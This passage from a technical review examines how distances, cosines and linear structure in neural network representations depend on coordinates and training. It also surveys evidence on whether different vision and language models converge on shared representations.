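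Their remedies include computing cosines between rows of the predicted table $XAB^{\top}$, which no rescaling affects, and training with normalised vectors. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, develops the second remedy and blames the training objective rather than the cosine. Keeping every item vector at length 1 during training would rule out the stretched solution, because stretching an axis would change some of the lengths. Normalising after training doesn't help, because the cosine already ignores length. Bouhsine accepts the warning for vectors trained without such a constraint.

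However, the proof does not account for some exceptions. Suppose four items lie at the corners (±0.71, ±0.71) of a square. If we multiply all the first coordinates by 1.22 and all the second by 0.71, every vector still has length 1, but the cosine between (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) rises from 0 to 0.5. More generally, an invertible linear map in $d$ dimensions can change the dot products in $d(d+1)/2$ independent ways, and fixing the length of one vector removes at most one of them. Steck and colleagues' simulation has 50 dimensions and therefore 1,275 such ways, but fixing the lengths of its 1,000 item vectors removes at most 1,000. Models such as CLIP normalise the vectors of a vast number of images and captions during training, so these exceptions should hardly matter for them.

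### Crowded directions

Cosines have another weakness, which can appear even if we don't change the coordinates. A network's vectors are often anisotropic, meaning that they cluster around a few directions instead of spreading evenly. Mimno and Thompson found this in skip-gram vectors, and Kawin Ethayarajh reported in 2019 that it was also true of the contextual vectors in every layer of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2.

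If the activations for *cat*, *dog* and *car* are given a third coordinate that is always 10, the cosine between *cat* and *dog* rises from 0.6 to 0.98, and the one between *cat* and *car* rises from −0.6 to 0.92. All three now seem very similar, although the distances between them haven't changed. We can therefore learn little from a cosine of 0.92 until we know the average for random pairs. Subtracting the mean of the three vectors from each one removes the shared part and gives cosines of 0.32 and −0.76.

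Subtracting the mean isn't enough if the large coordinate varies. Suppose it is 10 in some texts and −10 in others, for reasons unrelated to cats or cars. It will then dominate the Euclidean distances as well as the cosines. Whitening, a stronger correction, subtracts the mean, then rotates and stretches the space until the vectors vary equally in all directions.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues derive a form of whitening from an assumption about concepts. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change without the other. Language and gender are separable, because *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations. A change from English to French is not separable from a change from English to Russian. They propose measuring angles so that separable concepts are perpendicular, and call a dot product that does this a causal inner product.

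To find one, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept carries no information about its value for a separable concept. Learning that the word is French, for instance, shouldn't help us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. The formula they use is

$$\langle a,b\rangle_C=a^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(r)^{-1}\,b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are differences between read-out vectors, such as $r(\textit{queen})-r(\textit{king})$, and $\mathrm{Cov}(r)$ is the covariance matrix of all the read-out vectors, with each token counted once. If we multiply every read-out vector by an invertible matrix $B$, the covariance becomes $B\,\mathrm{Cov}(r)\,B^{\top}$ and the two changes cancel, so the result doesn't depend on the arbitrary coordinates. The assumption doesn't single out this formula, though. It leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues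 set all of them to 1 because they have no principle for choosing.

The corresponding squared distance between two activations is

$$(h-h')^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(r)\,(h-h')$$

This is the variance, over the vocabulary, of the difference between each token's scores under the two activations. In our example, the scores for *cat* minus those for *car* are 4, 4 and −8, with a standard deviation of 5.7. For *cat* and *dog*, the differences are 4, −4 and 0, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The stretch changes neither standard deviation, so *cat* stays closer to *dog* than to *car*.

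Behaviour determines a distance between final activations if we define distance by how differently the model scores the next token. But this distance compares predictions rather than concepts. "The cat" and "The cat sat on the" are both about a cat, yet different words should follow them. The distance also counts a difference in the score of an obscure token as much as the same difference in the score of *the*.

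Whitening the read-out vectors themselves also has a drawback, because it reduces the weight of broad distinctions relative to fine ones. In the earlier example with *cat*, *dog*, *car* and *bus*, *cat* was closer to *dog* than to *car* because the pattern separating animals from vehicles was stronger than the patterns within each kind. Whitening makes all the patterns equally strong, so the four words end up equally far apart, as in the rescaling where every item is similar only to itself. The effect is weaker, but still present, when there are many more words than dimensions, as in a language model.

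Park and colleagues tested their formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta. Most pairs were nearly perpendicular, but groups of related concepts, such as those involving verbs or pairs of languages, were not. The near-perpendicular pairs are weak evidence. According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, such orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that random directions in high-dimensional spaces are also nearly perpendicular, and that whitening can make unrelated vectors nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 1/64. The angles between related concepts are better evidence, since chance would make those nearly perpendicular too.

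### What identical outputs do guarantee

Linear changes can leave every output the same. Conversely, *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) asks what two models must share if they give the same probabilities for every text. It builds on Roeder, Metz and Kingma's 2021 result that, under certain conditions, the final activations of two such models differ only by a linear map.

The main step is short. Choose a reference token $y_0$. The formula for the softmax gives

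$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=h(x)\cdot\left(r(y)-r(y_0)\right)$$

If the activations have $d$ dimensions, take $d$ other tokens and write their differences $r(y)-r(y_0)$ as the rows of a matrix $R$. Let $\tilde R$ and $\tilde h$ be the matrix and the activations of the second model. Equal probabilities mean that $R\,h(x)=\tilde R\,\tilde h(x)$, so if $R$ is invertible,

$$h(x)=R^{-1}\tilde R\,\tilde h(x)$$

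The same matrix $R^{-1}\tilde R$ works for every text. In our example, with *rusted* as the reference, the differences for *purred* and *barked* are (3, 2) and (3, −2), and the log ratios after the text about a cat are 8 and 4. Only the activation (2, 1) fits these log ratios. With the stretched read-out vectors, the same log ratios give the activation (0.2, 1).

The result requires both the activations and the differences between read-out vectors to span the whole space, which is called a diversity condition. Suppose every read-out vector has a 0 in some third coordinate. That coordinate of the activations could then be 100 for *cat* and −100 for *dog*, or any other values, without affecting any score. Marconato and colleagues extend the result to models that don't meet the condition and to models with different numbers of dimensions. They show that the parts of the two models' activations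 that affect the scores are still related by a linear map, while the rest can differ arbitrarily.

Some linear properties therefore hold in every model with the same outputs if they hold in one. If the offset from *easy* to *easiest* is parallel to the offset from *lucky* to *luckiest* among one model's read-out vectors, then the log ratio of the probabilities of *easy* and *easiest* is always the same multiple of the log ratio for *lucky* and *luckiest*, whatever text comes before. A second model with the same probabilities must also have parallel offsets, at least within the part of the space that affects its scores.

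Yet researchers also see parallel offsets when they plot whole vectors, even though arbitrary differences in the unused part could hide them. Marconato and colleagues infer that these differences are small in practice. They suggest that the diversity condition may hold, or that the architecture or the training algorithm may favour some of the equivalent models.

Two separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem describes an ideal case. It also covers only the final activations. Lee and colleagues say that Park and colleagues' theory has the same limit, and warn against applying it to middle layers. Later layers can undo non-linear changes as well as linear ones, so a network's output constrains the distances in its middle layers even less.

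### A family of hypotheses

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that this is a family of different claims. Before we can say that two networks represent a concept in the same way, we must decide which changes to the encodings count as mere changes of description. Mathematicians call such a collection of reversible changes a group. Yao and colleagues compare three:

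- Isometries rotate, reflect or shift the space and preserve all distances.
- Similarities can also enlarge or shrink the whole space by one factor, so they preserve angles and the order of distances.
- Affine maps allow any invertible linear change as well as a shift.

A claim that holds under more of these changes is stronger, because it depends less on one network's coordinates. Yao and colleagues ask researchers to state the group, the kind of object they take a concept to be, the procedure for finding it and the property they claim it has.

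The kind of object matters because offsets and read-out directions change in different ways. In our example, the offset from *car* to *cat* shrinks from (4, 0) to (0.4, 0), while a read-out direction of (1, 0) grows to (10, 0). A program stores both as lists of numbers, so it's easy to treat them as the same kind of object and compare them by their cosine. Yao and colleagues also criticise a well-known study of how chat models refuse requests. In that study, Arditi and colleagues took a difference between average activations and either added it to the activations or removed its direction from them. Both interventions worked, but they support different claims, because only the first depends on the difference's length.

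A network's architecture sometimes determines which changes to its encodings leave its behaviour the same. A transformer's attention mechanism compares tokens through dot products between vectors called queries and keys. In the standard version, a matching change to the queries can undo any invertible linear change to the keys, so the function the network computes does not determine the cosine between two keys. Yao and colleagues point to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosines. It could discard different tokens in two networks with identical outputs. Changing the keys and queries in this way does not affect the main vectors that pass from layer to layer, so it is not an objection to measuring cosines between those vectors.

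Yao and colleagues accept that the distances in a particular trained network are real, but they argue that these distances are facts about that network and its training. Anyone who draws a more general conclusion has to show that the distances are stable across random starting values and training runs. This demand is reasonable for the decoder condition, under which distance is a guide to meaning in trained networks generally.

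### Distances, offsets and separability

The properties we might use to read concepts from encodings survive different changes:

| Change to the encodings | Order of distances | Cosines | Equal offsets | Linear separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating, reflecting or enlarging the whole space | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Adding one vector to every encoding | Kept | Can change | Kept | Kept |
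| Any invertible linear map | Can change | Can change | Kept | Kept |
| Any change to coordinates that no read-out vector uses | Can change | Can change | Kept in the coordinates in use | Kept if those in use suffice to separate |

Offsets and linear separability are thus safer than distances, but only offsets that are exactly equal are sure to stay equal under stretching. The offsets (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.98. Multiplying the first coordinate by 0.1 turns them into (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1), which are perpendicular. Real offsets match only roughly, so stretching can change how close to parallel they are. It can also change which word lies nearest to B − A + C, and therefore the score on an analogy test.

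Separability is more robust than distance, because if a plane separates animals from vehicles before an invertible linear change, the transformed plane separates them just as well afterwards. But Kennedy and colleagues' method chooses the plane with the widest margin, and the margin's width is a distance, so stretching the space can change which plane it chooses.

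## Are similar concepts close together inside neural networks, and do different networks agree?

A network's outputs largely don't determine the distances between its encodings, so we have to measure whether a trained network's encodings of *cat* and *dog* are close together. If they are, we can ask whether other networks arrange the same concepts in the same way. One set of similarities could help decode all the networks only if they do.

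### Cats, dogs and cars in two image classifiers

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, measured these distances in ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, two networks trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They showed both networks 100 pictures each of cats, dogs and cars and recorded the activity in the layer just before the final classifier. Each picture produced a vector of 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50 and 1,280 in MobileNetV2.

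They compared these vectors in four ways. Two were Euclidean and cosine distance. The third was Mahalanobis distance, which gives a difference less weight in directions where pictures of the same kind already vary a lot. The fourth, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares how activity is spread over the units. For each concept, Ponde and colleagues averaged the 100 vectors and divided the result by its total, so that its entries added up to 1. The divergence between two such patterns $P$ and $Q$ is

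$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k P(k)\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

and they averaged the two directions to make it symmetric. Suppose a layer has three units, and the patterns are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) for cats, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for dogs and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for cars. The averaged divergence is then 0.02 between cats and dogs and 1.26 between cats and cars.

In both networks, pictures of the same kind were closer together than pictures of different kinds, and cats and dogs were closer to each other than either was to cars. Measured by KL divergence, cats and cars were the farthest apart. Knowing that cats and dogs are the closest pair and cats and cars the farthest is just enough to pick one of the six possible labellings of three patterns.

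The Mahalanobis result is particularly useful because, in principle, an invertible linear transformation of the activations doesn't change this distance. But computing it requires estimating how the pictures vary in every direction, and 300 pictures are too few to do that in a space of more than a thousand dimensions.

This is a small test. With only three concepts, cats and dogs would be the closest pair one time in three by chance. The two networks also aren't independent, because they learned from the same labelled photographs. The cat and dog pictures seem to come from one public collection and the car pictures from another, so differences in photographic style may have widened the gap between the animals and the cars.

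Ponde and colleagues then tried two kinds of picture that ImageNet has no label for, microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian art form of geometric and floral patterns. The networks' activity was much less consistent across pictures of the same kind, and so were their predicted labels. For cats, dogs and cars, the five most frequent labels covered 89 to 99% of the pictures, but for the unfamiliar kinds they covered only 37 to 63%. A decoder that relies on each concept having one compact region could therefore work for *cat* but fail for *rangoli* in the same network.

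Some changes within a concept also changed the activity. Pictures of Turkish roads produced activity that differed more from the average pattern for Indian roads than other Indian pictures did, although different cameras could explain part of this. Sleeping and standing cats gave almost the same results. ImageNet training doesn't reward a network for separating cats by pose, so the network may treat two things as identical even when people can easily tell them apart.

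### Dog's neighbours in Net2Vec

*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) found that the neighbours of *dog* depended on the task given to the network. Fong and Vedaldi studied the filters of AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier. A filter is a unit that responds to one pattern wherever it occurs in an image. For each concept, they learned a list of weights, one per filter, that combined the filters' responses to detect the concept, and they treated this list as the concept's vector.

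They did this for two tasks. Segmentation means marking which pixels belong to a dog, and classification means deciding whether there is a dog anywhere in the picture. The five nearest concepts by cosine were:

| Concept | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| dog | cat 0.81, horse 0.73, muzzle 0.73, ear 0.72, tail 0.72 | muzzle 0.73, paw 0.65, tail 0.52, nose 0.47, torso 0.44 |
| wheel | bicycle 0.86, motorbike 0.66, carriage 0.54, wheelchair 0.53, water wheel 0.48 | headlight 0.66, car 0.53, bicycle 0.52, road 0.51, license plate 0.49 |

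A picture of a dog usually shows its muzzle too, so the classifiers for *dog* and *muzzle* learn from many of the same positive examples and end up with similar weights. They share fewer examples when the task is to mark pixels, because most of a dog's pixels aren't muzzle. A filter that responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows helps to mark any of these animals, so their vectors all have a large weight on that filter. Classification therefore tends to put related concepts close together, like *dog* and *leash* in word vectors, while segmentation tends to do this for similar ones, like *dog* and *wolf*. The difference is one of degree, since three parts of a dog are also among its nearest neighbours in the segmentation space.

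AlexNet was the same in both tasks, so the distances between its activations were too. Only the read-out directions that Fong and Vedaldi learned from those activations changed. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with the order of cats, dogs and cars that Ponde and colleagues found in activations, but anyone who measures similarity between weights needs to state the task that produced them.

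Fong and Vedaldi also compared their vectors with word2vec and WordNet for 501 concepts. The classification vectors matched both more closely than the segmentation vectors did. The word2vec result makes sense, since words for things that appear in the same scenes often appear in the same texts. The WordNet result is more surprising, because WordNet arranges concepts by kind and so should place *dog* nearer to *horse* than to *paw*.

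### Why broad distinctions come first

Training could produce such an order even when the training objective doesn't require it. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out how this happens in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by matrices, in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. The network receives an item $x$, computes a hidden encoding $h=W^1x$ and predicts the item's properties as $W^2h$. A single matrix could make the same predictions, but a network with two matrices learns them in a different order.

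Take four items that Saxe and colleagues use, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, with a slightly longer list of properties than theirs. All four grow, the animals move and the plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own, which is flying, swimming, bark or petals. Singular-value decomposition splits this table of items and properties into patterns, each with a strength $s$. If every pattern starts from a tiny value ε, the time to learn it has the same form that Karkada and colleagues found for word vectors, about $(\tau/s)\log(s/\varepsilon)$, where τ depends on the learning rate. With ε = 0.001 and time in units of τ, this gives:

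| What the pattern separates | Strength | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all four share it) | 2.65 | 3.0 |
| Animals from plants | 1.73 | 4.3 |
| Canary from salmon | 1 | 6.9 |
| Oak from rose | 1 | 6.9 |

This order arises because the update to each layer's matrix is proportional to the weights in the other layer's matrix. A pattern therefore grows exponentially, at a rate set by its strength, and stronger patterns soon become much larger than the others. A network with only one matrix reduces its remaining error on every pattern by the same fraction in each unit of time, so it learns broad and fine distinctions almost together.

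The theory also gives the distances between hidden encodings during training:

| Time | Canary to salmon | Canary to oak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 0.51 | 1.21 |
| 7 | 1.41 | 1.65 |

The canary is closer to the salmon than to the oak throughout training. At time 2.5 the oak is more than twice as far from the canary as the salmon is, but by the end it is only 1.2 times as far. How clearly a network separates kinds of things may therefore depend on when training stops. Small starting weights determine these distances, much as they do in word2vec.

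The network also makes mistakes while it learns. At time 2.5, it has learned much about animals in general but little about the difference between a canary and a salmon, so it gives the salmon a score of 0.38 for flying, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. The score later falls to 0. Saxe and colleagues compare this to false beliefs that nobody has taught children, such as that worms have bones.

The network learns the strongest distinctions first, even if they aren't the broadest. Saxe and colleagues show that distinctions between middle-level categories, such as *bird*, gain an advantage if those categories are especially different from one another in the data. But they also proved that broader distinctions are stronger when properties pass down a branching tree with occasional random changes. In an earlier simulation, a non-linear network followed a similar order, separating animals from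 plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

The theory applies less directly to ResNet-50. It assumes that the inputs are nearly uncorrelated, so all the similarity comes from shared properties in the output. An image classifier's target labels share no properties, so the label *cat* is no closer to *dog* than to *car*. The similarity is in the photographs, where cats and dogs both have fur and four legs. The order that Ponde and colleagues found must therefore come in good part from similarities between the photographs, which the exact solution doesn't include.

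### Topics in two language models

Text is closer to what the theory assumes, because *canary* and *salmon* share many of the words that can follow them. Language models' encodings can also match human ratings of similarity closely, as Xu and colleagues found with LLaMA. Ponde and colleagues looked at whole topics instead. They took 100 sentences on each topic and averaged the final-layer vectors of the tokens in each sentence, using BERT and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They then divided the average cosine distance between topics by the average distance within a topic, so a ratio of 1 means no separation:

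| Pair of topics | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science, Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security, theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hate speech, other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that the harder topics are for people to tell apart, the less the models separate them. The first two rows support this only for GPT-OSS-20B. In BERT, two branches of computer science are slightly farther apart, relative to their spread, than computer science and Shakespeare.

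The striking result in the last row comes from tweets that all concern the 2020 US presidential election, so the two groups share a subject, vocabulary and hashtags, and differ mainly in attitude. An average over all the tokens of a sentence is likely to reflect its topic and style far more than whether it is hateful. Ponde and colleagues also compared the shapes of the two clouds of vectors, and found a weak difference in GPT-OSS-20B and no significant one in BERT. Putting an instruction to classify hate speech before each tweet didn't help separate the groups. They point out that a classifier might still learn the boundary, so the groups could differ along some direction that contributes little to the overall distance.

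These results describe only the final layer, where an encoding mainly helps predict the next token in GPT-OSS-20B or a missing one in BERT. Other layers can look different. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds almost no similarity between different models at the embedding layer, where each token gets its first vector. The models have different token vocabularies, and the similarity emerges only in the middle layers. Image networks show roughly the reverse. Lenc and Vedaldi found in 2015 that early layers were easier to exchange between two networks than late ones, which is less surprising when both networks receive the same kind of pixels.

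### A matrix from English to Spanish

Researchers first found such agreement in word vectors. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, trained separate vectors on English and Spanish text and noticed that the numbers from one to five, and a handful of animals, formed similar shapes in both. They then looked for a single matrix $W$ that would carry every English vector $x_i$ to the vector $z_i$ of its Spanish translation, by minimising

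$$\sum_i\lVert Wx_i-z_i\rVert^2$$

They found $W$ using the 5,000 most common English words and their Google Translate translations, then tested it on the next 1,000. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by $W$ and chose the Spanish word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result.

| Translation | Right word nearest | Right word among nearest five |
|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 33% | 51% |
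| English to Czech | 27% | 47% |
| English to Spanish, with much more text | 53% | 75% |

Comparing spellings got only 13% of the Spanish words and 5% of the Czech words right on the first guess, so the matrix did far more than match similar spellings, such as English *animal* and Spanish *animal*. Only exact matches counted, so synonyms were errors. The accuracy of almost 90% in the abstract counts a translation as correct if it is among the nearest five words, and it covers only the 54% of words for which the method's confidence scores were highest.

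The result is good evidence for shared structure, but not specifically for shared distances, because a linear map needn't preserve distances. In the first of these tests, Mikolov and colleagues got the best results by mapping 800-dimensional English vectors to 200-dimensional Spanish ones. This mapping discards at least 600 dimensions of the English space, along with any distances within them.

### From pictures to words

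Two languages describe the same world in similar ways, so their word vectors might agree because the texts are similar. Comparing photographs with text is a harder test. In 2024, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues tested fourteen vision models and fourteen language models in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* A concept's visual vector was the average over its pictures, and its word vector was the average over Wikipedia sentences containing the word.

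They first reduced the larger space to the same number of dimensions as the smaller one, then allowed only rotations and reflections. Unlike the translation matrix, these can't change distances, so they can succeed only if the two arrangements already have similar shapes. They used about 70% of some 7,200 pairs of concepts and words to find the rotation and the rest to test it. In the test, the rotated picture vector had to land near the right word among 79,059 candidates.

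With Li and colleagues' best pair of models, ResNet-152 and the language model OPT-30B, the right word was among the nearest 100 for 64.1% of the concepts, compared with 0.15% for random guessing and 0.6% for a mapping based only on word length and frequency. Larger language models did better. But the right word was the nearest one only about one time in twenty. Li and colleagues describe a neighbourhood of 100 words as roughly a broad semantic class, so the two kinds of model agree much better on the general category of what a picture shows than on the specific thing.

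ResNet models learned from human category labels, which may have brought some of the structure of language into their vectors. MAE models provide better evidence because they learned without labels, by filling in missing parts of images. They scored lowest of the three families of vision models but still far above the baselines.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) generalizes from such findings, proposing that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and texts correspond to the shadows, and whatever produces both corresponds to the real things.

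Their measure compares nearest neighbours. For each of $n$ items, one finds the $k$ nearest other items in network A and again in network B. If these sets are $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, the score is the average share of neighbours they have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models their captions. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Among 78 vision models, the ones that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than the ones that did badly.

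The scores were low, with a maximum of about 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. With 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, two unrelated networks would share only 0.1 neighbours out of ten on average, so the agreement is weak but unlikely to be due to chance.

Huh and colleagues suggest that there are fewer ways for a network to do many tasks well than to do a few well, so training on many tasks leaves networks less room to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to represent the best solution, if there is one. They acknowledge that a system that learned from touch might never represent everything a vision model does, because touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

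### Neighbours or distances?

The nearest-neighbour measure ignores most of the distances, as a made-up example shows. Suppose two networks place six concepts on a line:

| | cat | dog | oak | rose | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 4 | 5 |

With $k=1$, the score is a perfect 1 because each concept has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, even though animals are close to plants in one network and to vehicles in the other. Ignoring the other distances matters for decoding, because only one labelling of the six points fits all the distances in network A, while 48 fit the nearest neighbours alone. We can reorder the three pairs and swap the two members of each pair without changing which points are nearest neighbours.

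Much of the criticism of the hypothesis in 2026 concerns this difference. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score as more similar even when they have nothing in common. One reason is width. Measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the dot products between items at once, depend on correlations between the coordinates of the two networks. If the vectors are independent and have $d_x$ and $d_y$ coordinates of variance 1, the squared covariances between them add up on average to

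$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

With 1,024 items and vectors of 4,096 and 1,024 numbers, the score expected by chance is about 4,100 instead of 0. CKA divides the score by the networks' own internal similarities, but the chance score still grows with the width of the vectors. If we instead compare each item's $k$ nearest neighbours among $n$ items, the share that two networks have in common by chance is only $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width.

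The other reason is depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers to compare, so they often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, each another chance of a high score, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both at once. They shuffle the items in one network, so that the picture of a cat might go with a caption about a bridge, and repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They then count only the amount by which the real score exceeds a threshold that nearly all the shuffled scores fall below. After this correction, the trend in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Agreement remained about which items are neighbours, but not about how far away those neighbours are. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian"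 hypothesis, that networks converge only on which items are near each other.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the global trend. Suppose, for example, that one pair of layers scores 0.50 with the real pairing and 0.20 after shuffling, and another scores 0.52 and 0.50. The first pair clearly agrees, but the correction compares the highest real score, 0.52, with the highest shuffled score, 0.50, so almost nothing is left. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question, though they accept that the original evidence, shared neighbours, is among the weaker forms of agreement.

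Even the agreement about neighbours depends on the size of the test. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with about a million pairs of pictures and captions instead of 1,024, the tendency of better language models to agree more with vision models became much weaker. With about a thousand items, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, which a broad category such as *animals* or *buildings* could fill. To agree on the nearest ten out of a million, or 0.001%, two networks must make much finer distinctions. This fits the result of Li and colleagues, whose rotations often found the right class but seldom the right word.

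*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) is more favourable, finding that the trend continues in newer language models as long as the captions are clean and informative. Separately trained vision and language models can even agree more than models trained to match pictures with text. They still agree much less than two models of the same kind, such as two vision models.

Comparisons between two language models also need a baseline. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Much of the similarity must therefore come from their shared architecture, and the models' width may have inflated both figures, because width affects CKA. Among the trained models, agreement was strongest on hard problems where their reasoning failed, so two models can arrange their inputs similarly but then use them differently.

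*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but notes that there is no consensus on what the networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence. It argues that two networks may agree because they have picked up the same spurious correlation, so we need a further account of what determines an encoding's content, probably one based on how the network uses it. For example, if cats in photographs were usually on sofas, two networks could agree perfectly on an encoding that was partly about sofas.

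### Translation without paired examples

All the comparisons so far use pairs, such as a word and its translation or a picture and its caption. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that needs no pairs. It works on text encoders, which turn a whole passage into a single vector, mostly for use in search. Given a million vectors from one encoder and a million from another, computed from different texts, vec2vec learns to translate between the two spaces.

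For each encoder, one small network converts its vectors to a shared space and another converts them back. Training combines several demands:

- Other networks, the discriminators, try to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool them.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own encoder must return unchanged.
- So must a vector that goes to the other encoder's space and back.
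- The dot products between vectors must stay the same after translation.

The first requirement makes the translated cloud of vectors look like the real one, but a translation that mixes up which vector belongs to which text could also meet it. The last requirement prevents most of these mix-ups because it keeps similar texts close together. If both clouds are irregular enough, there should be only one good way to fit one onto the other.

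Jha and colleagues tested the translations on 65,536 new texts, in batches of 8,192. A translation was right if the nearest vector in the batch came from the same text. They also used medical records, which differ a lot from the Wikipedia-based training texts:

| From and to | New Wikipedia-based texts: right | Cosine | Medical records: right | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 0.80 | 60% | 0.74 |
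| Granite to GTE | 95% | 0.87 | 8% | 0.85 |
| GTR to E5 | 84% | 0.83 | 1% | 0.82 |
| Stella to GTE | 100% | 0.92 | 100% | 0.91 |

For the first three pairs, using the vectors without translation would give about 0% on the Wikipedia-based texts. The last pair's result is less impressive than it looks because Stella and GTE both build on BERT, and their vectors match perfectly even without translation.

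The medical records show that average cosine can be a poor guide to accuracy. In translation from Granite to GTE, the average cosine fell only from 0.87 to 0.85, while accuracy fell from 95% to 8%. Medical records are probably so similar that their vectors are close together, so a translated vector can land in the right region but still be matched to the wrong record.

Results were also weaker for CLIP, which learned from pictures as well as text. Granite's vectors matched the right CLIP vector 35% of the time, and GTE's almost never did. Training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

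More direct methods failed, even on an easier task. Jha and colleagues gave several standard matching algorithms vectors of the same texts from both encoders, in shuffled order. When the encoders had different backbones, none of the algorithms did noticeably better than chance, including one that compares the distances within each set. The success of vec2vec suggests that the spaces share enough structure to be matched and that the difficulty was in finding the match. Roads and Love had left that problem unsolved for concepts.

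Jha and colleagues regard their results as evidence for a stronger Platonic hypothesis, limited to networks with the same type of data and the same training objective. The limit matters because text encoders such as E5 and GTE are trained with contrastive objectives, which pull related texts together and push unrelated ones apart. That training is a strong reason to expect two encoders to agree, but it doesn't apply to the middle layers of a language model.

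A translator of this kind can also help decode vectors. For some pairs of encoders, Jha and colleagues recovered information from as many as 80% of a set of 50 company emails, given only vectors from an encoder they treated as unknown. They used the shared geometry to match these vectors to vectors from a second encoder. Because they could run any text through the second encoder, they had vectors whose texts they already knew.

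## Are relations between concepts linear inside neural networks?

Word vectors became famous because similar words have nearby vectors and because relations such as country to capital appear as directions. The linear representation hypothesis extends the second idea to neural networks in general. The hypothesis is that they represent concepts as directions in latent space. Lee and colleagues found five papers that used the hypothesis's name by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. A substantial share of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it.

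### Four claims under one name

The name covers at least four claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| An attribute is readable | A weighted sum of a text's activations shows whether the text is French | Train a linear probe on some texts and try it on others |
| A direction steers the output | Adding one vector to the activations turns an English continuation into a French one | Add the vector and check what else changes |
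| A relation is a constant offset | The step from France to Paris equals the step from Japan to Tokyo | Compare the offsets |
| A relation is a linear map | One matrix turns the encoding of any country into that of its capital | Apply the matrix to new countries |

A linear probe is a classifier that uses only a weighted sum of the activations. As with decoders for brain scans, a successful probe shows that the information is present, but testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention. Lee and colleagues distinguish these as the formation and the use of a representation.

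A constant offset is a special case of a linear map. It takes a subject's vector $s$ to $s+b$, while the general form is $Ws+b$, where $W$ is a matrix. The matrix matters when several subjects share an answer. Suppose the first coordinate of a musician's vector encodes the instrument and the second encodes everything else, with the trumpeters Miles Davis at (1, 5) and Louis Armstrong at (1, −3), and the tuba player Carol Jantsch at (−1, 2). A matrix that keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to 0 maps both trumpeters to (1, 0) and Jantsch to (−1, 0). The offsets from the three musicians to their instruments are (0, −5), (0, 3) and (0, −2), so no single offset can map all three correctly.

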